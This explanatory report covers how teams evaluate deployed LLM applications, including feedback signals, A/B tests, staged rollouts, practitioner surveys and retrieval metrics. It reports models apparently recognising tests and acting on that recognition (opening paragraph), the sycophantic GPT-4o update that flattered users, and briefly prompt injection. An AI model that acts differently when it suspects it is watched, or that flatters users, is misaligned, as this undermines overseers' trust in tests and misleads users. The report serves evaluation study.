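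Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. In 43% of the test conversations in Anthropic's safety audit, a judge found signs that Mythos 5.2 believed it was in a test and linked them to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes these results and complains that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects.

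These results come from safety tests, and models may be less likely to identify refund requests as tests. The shop can still avoid obvious clues such as a customer named "Test User" or an order numbered 0000.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Practitioners disagree about whether to write tests before or after seeing failures. Anthropic recommends building tests for planned abilities before an agent has them, because two engineers can read the same specification differently and writing a test forces them to agree on what it means. *AI Evals* generally advises against writing tests first because language models can fail in too many ways to predict, so teams may spend time on tests for problems that never occur. It makes an exception for specific rules whose success criteria are already clear. Mullen and Gunderman would also wait to write tests until developers can use the agent for some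 of their own work.

All three positions rest on experience, not controlled comparisons. They are compatible in the shop's case, because the shop can write the $150 mixer task from its policy before the assistant works, but it probably wouldn't think to test for unmentioned faults until someone had read the traces.

A stronger objection to error analysis is that tests based on past failures miss new ones. The assistant can pass every test in the regression suite and still have other faults. Reading 100 traces can miss faults too. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of it.

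Husain and Shankar partly accept the objection. They recommend repeating error analysis regularly, and *AI Evals* advises including some random traces each time, because searches for known problems tend to find only those problems. Developers can also test inputs similar to those that failed. In Lee and Kahng's tool, the user explains why an output was wrong, and a model generates three similar inputs to check whether the explanation holds. After the kettle failure, developers might add tests about a toaster delivered 50 days ago or a blender bought as a gift.

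Those tests would still resemble the original failure, so they wouldn't reveal a fault like Claude Code's caching bug unless someone thought to make the simulated customer wait. That bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

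## What can be learned from real users after release?

When the kitchen shop's assistant goes live, customers send it requests that nobody at the shop thought to test. These conversations have no success criteria, since nobody has worked out in advance whether, for example, a particular customer is due a refund. Few customers say whether they got what they came for, so the shop has to infer it from ratings, complaints and behaviour.

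### Ratings and complaints

Users can give direct feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few people press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

People who leave ratings may also differ from people who don't. Suppose 800 of the shop's next 1,000 customers get what they need. If 2% of those 800 press thumbs up and 10% of the other 200 press thumbs down, the shop receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. Its approval rate is 44%, although 80% of customers got what they needed. If the shop then starts thanking people for positive ratings, and 5% of the well-served customers now press thumbs up, approval rises to 67% even though the replies haven't improved.

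Complaints are just as selective, but they come with a real example and can reveal a problem that nobody expected, as they did with Claude Code. Anthropic warns that user feedback leans towards severe problems and rarely explains why something failed. Complaints also miss mistakes in the customer's favour, since hardly anyone reports a refund they should not have received. Other mistakes may go unreported because the customer believes the answer, as when she is wrongly told that her kettle is no longer covered.

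### What users do after a reply

A customer who writes "no, I said it doesn't heat" is giving feedback without pressing a rating button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the reply had left out. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

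Not all of this feedback indicates failure. People often add details as they go, and a request to label a chart's axis may just be the next step. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Similarly, a customer who persuades the shop's assistant to give a refund after 13 months will probably thank it.

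Abandonment is harder to interpret, because a customer who closes the chat window may have her answer or may have given up. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops writing.

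The 79% share of invisible failures depends partly on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object. In the longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. When Potts and Sudhof gave newer models 2,000 of the single messages, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most failures were still invisible. But no users saw the new replies, so this test can't show whether people now object more often. The failures were also labeled by language models, not by the people who had the conversations.

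Task completion is closer to what the shop wants to know. The shop's payment records show whether a customer received a refund, and linking them to the phone system would show whether she had to call staff to get it. Completion is less useful for requests that leave no record, such as a question about cleaning a pan, and an improper refund counts as a success.

Retention, the share of users who come back, means different things for different products. A developer who opens a coding assistant every day probably finds it useful, but a customer who returns to a support assistant the next morning probably still has the same problem. Many other things also affect retention. Nam and her colleagues found that developers whose messages were more positive were more likely to keep using the assistant, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

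### Can software tell when a user is dissatisfied?

A language model can read every conversation and estimate how the user felt. Nam's team used Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the tone of developers' messages. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share that had ratings. At first it often classified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate pasted text from the developer's own words. On a sample of turns, the results matched the judgement of two researchers 75% of the time. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model's satisfaction scores agreed with manual reviews in over 87% of cases.

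In both studies, though, reviewers rather than users checked the model. Results are weaker when researchers use the users' own reports. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) uses 824 messages from conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such a reply, so flagging messages at random would be right at the same rate. The best methods were right about 33% of the time, averaged across different thresholds for flagging, so on average about two in three flags were wrong. GPT-5.1, without any training on the task, reached about 26%.

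One dissatisfied user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, then replied with just "SHORTER". Some methods could detect cases like this better when they compared the message with the user's previous one. However, the dataset is small, and many dissatisfied people may not show it in what they write.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' scores with 90 people's ratings of 6,474 replies about recipes, gifts, travel and learning plans. The scores of judges given no information about the user had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ratings. A judge given a summary of how the user had rated earlier replies reached 0.36. Most of the tests used a small model, and a stronger one did somewhat better on a subset of users. The participants were mainly Chinese students, so the figures may not apply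 to other users.

At this level of accuracy, the shop can use such a detector to choose conversations for its expert to read. It shouldn't report the detector's output as a satisfaction rate.

### Users can misjudge their own results

Even a perfect detector of user satisfaction would measure only what users believe. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such beliefs in a trial run by METR. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. When AI tools were allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

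The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had recorded their own working times, so they must have misjudged how long the work would have taken without the tools.

The trial was small, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time with AI, and the AI tools it tested are now old. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

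METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also lowered pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR believes AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't say by how much.

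METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

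The original trial therefore can't show that today's tools slow people down, but it does show that sincere, experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. If the shop wants to know whether its assistant saves customers time, it should measure the time from first message to refund as well as asking them.

### What an A/B test costs

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and compares the results. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a version so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a problem.

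Suppose the current assistant resolves 70% of customers' problems and the developers hope a new version will resolve 72%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the test's power), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the usual formula for the size of each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

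n = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,067

The shop needs about 8,000 customers in each group. If 500 customers a day use the assistant, the test takes about a month. Smaller improvements take much longer to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of customers:

| Rise in success rate | Customers in each group | Days at 500 customers a day |
|---|---|---|
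| 70% to 80% | 290 | 1–2 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 | 5 |
| 70% to 72% | 8,070 | 32 |
| 70% to 71% | 32,600 | 130 |

These figures assume the shop knows every customer's outcome. If it relied on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and 2% of customers gave one, it would need about 400,000 customers in each group to collect 8,000 ratings, and those ratings would still come from an unusual minority.

Developers can also spoil a test by checking it every day and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. Measuring many outcomes has a similar effect. With 20 independent outcomes and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

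### What randomisation can't settle

Random assignment lets a team attribute a difference between the groups to the new version. If customers return many unwanted gifts after Christmas, the returns affect both groups, whereas comparing December with January would mix the assistant's effect with the season's. The groups can still differ by chance, but the calculation above allows for that.

A randomised test can show whether a new version changes an outcome, but not whether the shop chose the right outcome to measure. Suppose the shop counts a problem as resolved when the customer doesn't ask for a member of staff. A new version refuses late returns so firmly that fewer customers ask, and the resolution rate rises from 70% to 72%. The new version did cause the rise, but the shop is now counting some problems as resolved when the customer has a faulty kettle and a valid claim.

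Companies often choose outcomes that their software can record for every user. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) uses engagement as its main sign of success, measured by how many people use the product and how much they use it. *SkillChain* (2026), which concerns a shopping assistant, includes among its measures the time users spend on a reply and whether they scroll to the end. Users may spend a long time on a reply because it is interesting or because it is confusing.

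*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tries to predict the results of A/B tests on a deployed assistant. Each test takes seven days, so the company can test only a few of the versions its teams propose. The researchers run a new version on 4,832 stored cases. A classifier then estimates how likely users would be to return within six hours, and a formula fitted to earlier experiments converts these estimates into a predicted change in engagement.

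They tested the method on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It achieved an F₁ score of 81.1% at identifying significant changes, and never predicted a rise where engagement significantly fell, or the reverse. Using the classifier's scores without the conversion gave an F₁ score of 34.3% and 31 such errors. Predictions were less accurate when the two versions used models of similar ability, as when a shop has only edited its system prompt. The method predicts only engagement, which is as ambiguous as retention.

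### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

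Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests of abilities such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, it looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users seemed to like the new version.

Experts at OpenAI had also spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off or worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before and had researchers working on related problems, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease.

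The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version, and users could like replies that were bad for them. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a feeling that something is wrong. He also wonders who regularly presses thumbs up, and suspects that training on those ratings rewards replies designed to keep people engaged. He rejects the theory that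 OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, and says the update may have been better for most tasks and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate.

OpenAI announced that it had added sycophancy tests to its release checks and would block releases over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline tests and A/B experiments, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

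The case is good evidence that favourable ratings can accompany a bad change. It is weaker evidence that testers' instincts should decide releases, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI also published no figures from the A/B test and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings.

### Releasing in stages

A team can let an application act alone in stages, which can limit the damage from faults its tests missed. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot, approved in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

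The first stage protects patients directly because a physician can stop a bad prescription, but it provides limited evidence about the error rate. Even if physicians found nothing wrong in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, about four of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before any physician had looked at it.

The size of a weekly sample limits what it can reveal. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, they would have an 18% chance of finding an error in a given week. If a faulty update pushed the rate to 10%, the chance would be 88%. Small samples can therefore catch a sudden jump in errors quickly but may miss a slow rise for months. The physicians' verdicts also show only whether they agree with the prescription, not whether the patient's skin improves.

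An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, has longer stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review.

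The shop could copy this plan by having staff approve the first 100 refunds and check the next 400 soon after payment. If it changes the model, it should go back to the first stage, because reviews of the old model's decisions are weak evidence about the new model's.

### Privacy limits on reading conversations

This monitoring requires a person or software to read what users wrote. Customers may include addresses, payment details or health problems in a message about a kettle, and they may not expect staff to study it. Privacy rules can also make faults harder to find, as they did for Anthropic in 2025.

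Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to sell user data or transfer it to third parties, with a few exceptions. One exception lets the company share data with the state and with approved auditors so they can evaluate the system. The company must remove patients' identities from any individual records it shares for outside validation.

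Removing identifying details can also remove the evidence a reviewer needs. If the shop deletes order numbers from its conversations, its expert can't look up when the kettle arrived and so can't judge whether the assistant was right to refuse. Software can add the relevant facts first (delivered 36 days ago, $45, no earlier refund) and then delete the name and order number. Even then, an unusual story in the customer's own words might identify her.

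The shop could instead read only the conversations of customers who agree to it. The ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied came from people who received free access in return for letting their conversations be published with identifying details removed. But people with sensitive problems may be less willing to agree, and their conversations could go wrong in different ways. In Wang's results, the judge that best predicted users' satisfaction needed a record of how each person had rated earlier replies, which the shop would also have to store and protect.

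## Which evaluation methods do practitioners use, and do they help?

Most evidence about how teams evaluate LLM applications comes from interviews and small surveys of volunteers. These studies are better at showing which methods teams use, and why, than how common each method is.

### What teams report doing

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about agents already in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% LLM judges and 42% fixed rules.

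The 74% represents only 23 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. Only three more respondents used judges than rules. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could tick several methods, so the figure includes everyone who used human checks, whether or not they relied on them most.

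Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Four of the other five built their sets from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth wrote its set from scratch with expert labels. Some teams customise the agent for each client, so no single set would fit. Others get feedback slowly. For example, mistakes by an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals may show up only later, as a delayed approval or a financial loss.

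Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Some worked at companies with fewer than five people and others at companies with more than 500. The study sorts their work into ten practices:

| Practice | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Working out which qualities to evaluate | 14 |
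| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Informal checks | 12 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| Documenting methods and decisions | 6 |

Much of this work is negotiation. One team settled on groundedness, the measure that missed the kitchen shop's kettle mistake, because colleagues objected to it least. Only three participants used LLM judges, and none ran a large public benchmark suite on their product.

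*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey. The researchers emailed the survey to 12,878 people and received 332 responses, 182 of them about work with language models. About half (50.6%) had tried LLM judges, 36.7% had tried A/B tests, and 29.6% had tried running offline evaluations automatically on a schedule. Every team interviewed used canary releases, which give a new version to a small group first, often the company's own staff. Microsoft had built tools for LLM judges, which may help explain why such judges were more common there than among van der Maden's participants.

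In the original Microsoft study, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort, and 36.3% said that evaluation was lacking or inconsistent. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport these figures, writing that the teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and documents of 157 popular open-source agents instead of asking developers about their practices. It found conventional software tests in 87.3% of the projects, but evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks in only 49.7%. Only eight projects had tests for attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The study did not measure whether the tests work or how often anyone runs them.

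Practitioners seem to make little use of public measurement tools. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people in 2024 and found that no more than two used any given public tool. Half were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because a model may have seen the answers in training. The interviews covered only harmful portrayals of social groups, which depend heavily on context, so public tools may fit other work better.

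### When a person approves the agent's work

Human review is often part of the product in deployed agents. Of the 60 people who answered Pan's question on this, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. At one company, an agent recommends how to handle technical faults, and an engineer decides whether to follow each recommendation. By accepting or rejecting them, the engineer prevents some bad actions and also grades the agent.

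These two jobs can interfere with each other. Suppose the kitchen shop's staff review every refund its assistant proposes. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong, and staff catch 40 of them. Only 10 wrong refunds go out, and the recorded error rate is 4%, close to the true 5%. After months of mostly correct proposals, staff read less carefully and catch only 25 of 50. The recorded error rate falls to 2.5%, as if the assistant had improved, while wrong refunds going out rise from 10 to 25. A second person could detect this by rechecking 200 of the 975 approved refunds, and would expect to find about five mistakes.

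Reviewing every output is expensive, so some teams in Pan's study have an LLM judge give each one a confidence score. Experts then read the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

Estimating the overall error rate requires the random sample. Say the judge gives 200 of 1,000 replies low confidence scores, and experts find that 60 of these are bad. They also read a random 80 of the other 800 and find four bad ones, which suggests about 40 among the 800. The estimated total is 100 bad replies, or 10%, but experts would have found only 60 by reading just the low-scoring replies. The estimate is rough, because with four bad replies in a sample of 80, the true number among the 800 could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 100.

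### Are companies losing trust in automated checks?

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys in which the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether companies let agents change live software based only on automated evaluations, without human review. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

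The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at companies with autonomous agents. With a group of that size, the 95% interval for the 56% figure is roughly 47% to 65%. If July's group was of similar size, a fall of 19 points would rarely happen by chance alone.

However, two surveys a month apart can't establish a trend, and these two had separate groups of respondents, made up of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in that month. Companies seldom adopt software that fast, so the two groups probably differed in ways that could have affected both results. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, because in both months these people were more willing than average to skip human review.

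The August survey also found that 61% of respondents whose companies test before release had seen at least one feature or agent pass its tests and then fail a customer in the past year. This sounds like a damning result for testing, but it depends on how much each company released. If a company makes 50 releases a year and each has a 2% chance of failing in this way, the chance of at least one failure is:

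1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The figure does confirm that tests miss things. It can't show whether companies that test have fewer failures than companies that don't.

### The dispute over informal checks

In an informal check, which practitioners call a vibe check, someone tries a few requests and judges the replies by feel. These checks are common among both model users and product builders. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all with technical backgrounds. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. But 83% wanted tools to make their checks more structured or automatic.

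Many researchers treat informal checks as a stopgap. Lee and Kahng describe developers stuck in a cycle of making small edits to a prompt and checking each one against a few examples. Such checks are unreliable for comparing versions. Suppose the shop's current assistant handles 90% of requests correctly and a new version handles 80%. If someone tries ten random requests on each, the new version will do at least as well as the old one about 38% of the time.

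Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these checks are a necessary response to how language models work, rather than only a temporary measure. Some of their participants called the checks irreplaceable. A general-purpose model may do well on benchmarks and badly in a particular product. Reasonable people disagree about what a correct output is, and familiar metrics often don't match what users experience. The researchers add that new evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

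These reasons are not equally strong. Easier tools would remove the last one. Disagreement about which outputs are correct is a more lasting problem, but it affects informal checks too, since one person's impression can't resolve it. Practitioners' continued use of informal checks doesn't show that they need them, because the checks are also quick and easy. The study recorded what people said they did, but didn't compare the faults found by informal checks with those found by formal tests.

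The best argument for informal checks is that people can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure. If a new version of the shop's assistant is patronising in 60% of its replies, someone who reads five of them has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.4⁵). The existing tests would miss the problem if none of them covered tone. But the same reader would have only a 23% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of replies. People can also see a fault without recognising it. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the flattering GPT-4o but didn't flag flattery, and Anthropic's staff used Claude Code without finding its caching bug.

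The result also depends on who evaluates the application. One of van der Maden's participants described a session in which an application did something only loosely related to the user's request. The technical staff considered this a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done what she wanted. Itzhak and colleagues simulated such differences between users by having a language model judge pairs of answers to coding problems from different users' viewpoints. In a comparison between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, one model's share of wins for a beginner rose from 3% to 77% when the problems were reworded to suit a beginner. The share was 6% when they were reworded without a particular user in mind.

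Many teams use informal checks to decide what to test formally. One participant in van der Maden's study first tries prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generates many outputs with different models and settings for users to rate. Another writes down what they dislike about outputs and turns the list into criteria for an LLM judge. A third works on a creative writing assistant. She runs the same prompt for different characters, reads the results aloud and scores each out of ten in a spreadsheet, but still describes this as based on vibes.

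Van der Maden and colleagues also want teams to make their checks more systematic. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the informal step will ever become unnecessary. It probably won't while models keep changing, because a new model can produce a kind of fault that no existing criterion covers. The shop's director should therefore keep reading some replies without a checklist, but she shouldn't use her impression of ten replies to choose between two similar versions.

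### Does systematic evaluation improve products?

There is little controlled evidence on whether these methods help. The closest is an experiment by Lee and Kahng, in which 16 university students in South Korea wrote prompts for a model that moderates online comments. Each student did the task twice, for up to ten minutes each time. In one session they used the researchers' tool, which generated test cases and suggested changes to the prompt. In the other they used an ordinary prompt editor and could add test cases only by hand.

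After each session, the students labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions under each student's final prompt. The average F₁ score was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). The students also built larger test sets with the tool, averaging 14 cases instead of eight. Without it, four of the 16 students finished with prompts that changed none of the model's 20 decisions.

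The experiment can't isolate the effect of testing, because the tool also suggested improvements to the prompt. Both groups had some test cases, so the experiment doesn't compare testing with no testing. It also measured whether the model did what the prompt's author wanted, which is an important step towards serving users but not the same as serving them.

Lee and Kahng also ran their method for eight rounds with simulated authors that followed fixed policies. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.7% in the first round and reached 58.8% by the eighth. Most of the gain came in the first round, which fits Anthropic's advice to start with a small set of tasks.

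There is better evidence that more testing finds more faults in the code around a model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of the code lines that depend on the model's output, such as those that read a tool call, with a range of 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught 34% of them on average.

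They then built a system that generates tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of which were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. On a set of 250 bugs from the projects' histories, its tests caught 43, while the best general-purpose test generator caught two. This is strong evidence that the extra tests find real defects, although they missed 83% of the historical bugs. The results don't show how many users the defects affected, and code tests of this kind can't measure whether a customer understood a reply.

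*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses case studies to argue that its method makes faults quicker to trace. It acknowledges that a large study comparing development with and without such testing would give stronger evidence of the benefits.

Companies and practitioners are more confident. One of van der Maden's participants reported that keeping records and materials from earlier evaluations had saved his team weeks. Tursio said that its stored tests had made moving to a new model much faster. Both accounts are plausible, but a team's second migration may be faster because it has done one before. Teams that spent months on evaluation and gained nothing are also less likely to publish their experience.

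In the Microsoft survey, Nahar and colleagues asked respondents whether each practice had helped. For every practice with reported figures, at least 93% of those who had tried it found it at least somewhat useful. These ratings are weak evidence that the practices help, because nearly all the practices scored equally well. LLM judges were also rated highly, yet 65.6% of respondents agreed that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts. Nahar and colleagues say they did not rigorously test how well the practices work. Users can also be wrong about what helps them, as METR's first trial of AI coding tools showed.

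A proper trial would randomly assign teams to different ways of testing and then measure how well their applications served real users. It would need many teams, because some are much better than others whatever method they use. Suppose that the applications' success rates typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points (the standard deviation), and that systematic evaluation adds 5 points. With the same power and significance level as the shop's A/B test, the number of teams in each group would be:

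n = 2 × 7.84 × 10² / 5² ≈ 63

The study would need about 126 teams, each building a whole application. If evaluation added 10 points, 32 teams would be enough. A large company could run a cheaper version by randomly choosing which planned features get a full test suite before release, then comparing how often customers complete what they came to do with each group of features.

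## When a score is low, how does a team find the part to change?

A team can have good tests and still not know what to do about a bad result. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 described trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The study calls this the results-actionability gap.

Some results are too vague to act on. One team asked a young Black woman to try its chatbot, and she found it patronising. The team had not noticed this and agreed it had to respond, but nobody could tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the flow of the conversation.

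Other results are precise but have no obvious cause. One participant asked what her company would do if its product got a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer she got was that the team would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score. The cause of a score like that could be the search, the prompt, the model or several parts together. Some teams find it easier to start again than to locate the fault.

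A team needs more detail to diagnose the problem behind a vague comment. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend asking experts to explain why an output fails, not just to mark it wrong. The woman who tested the chatbot could likewise point to the sentences that bothered her. The team could then change one thing and ask her to compare the two versions without telling her which is which. Investigating a low score is different, and usually starts with measuring the parts separately.

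### Measuring the search and the answer separately

When an application answers from documents, a team can check whether the search found the right text, whether that text supports the reply, and whether the reply addresses the question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed three measures that a language model can compute without a reference answer:

Faithfulness = supported statements / all statements in the reply

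Context relevance = retrieved sentences needed for the answer / all retrieved sentences

Answer relevance = average similarity between the user's question and questions a model writes to fit the reply

Faithfulness is another name for groundedness, so if the search finds only the 30-day rule and the reply wrongly refuses to take back the broken kettle, the reply still gets a perfect faithfulness score. The other two measures don't detect the mistake either. Context relevance is 1 because the answer needs every retrieved sentence. A model asked what question the reply answers would probably write one very close to the customer's, so answer relevance would also be high.

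The missing measure is recall, the share of the needed passages that the search found. The customer's case needs both the 30-day rule and the rule on faulty goods, and the search found only one of them, so recall is 1/2. Newer tools such as *ragR* (2026) include a version of recall, but it requires a reference answer, so someone has to work out in advance what a correct reply needs.

Es and colleagues tested their measures on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. People chose between two answers or two sets of passages, and the measures matched their choices in 95% of pairs for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The researchers had deliberately made one item in each pair worse, for example by asking a model for an incomplete answer, so ordinary failures may be harder to detect. However, the study used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and the models available for judging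 have improved since then.

Separate measures can also reveal differences that an overall score hides. *The RAT* (2026) compared 27 combinations of search method, model and dataset and found that systems with almost the same task success could differ sharply in how well they followed policy.

*RAG-X* (2026), a newer framework for medical question answering, combines measures of the search and the answer to separate well-supported successes from "lucky guesses". The shop can do something similar. It simulates 100 customers who want to return faulty goods after more than 30 days but don't say outright that anything is wrong. The assistant serves only 20 of them correctly:

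| | Correct outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty-goods rule in the context** | 12 | 18 |
| **Rule missing** | 8 | 62 |

The rule was missing in 62 of the 80 failures, so the search is the most likely cause. The eight successes without the rule were lucky guesses.

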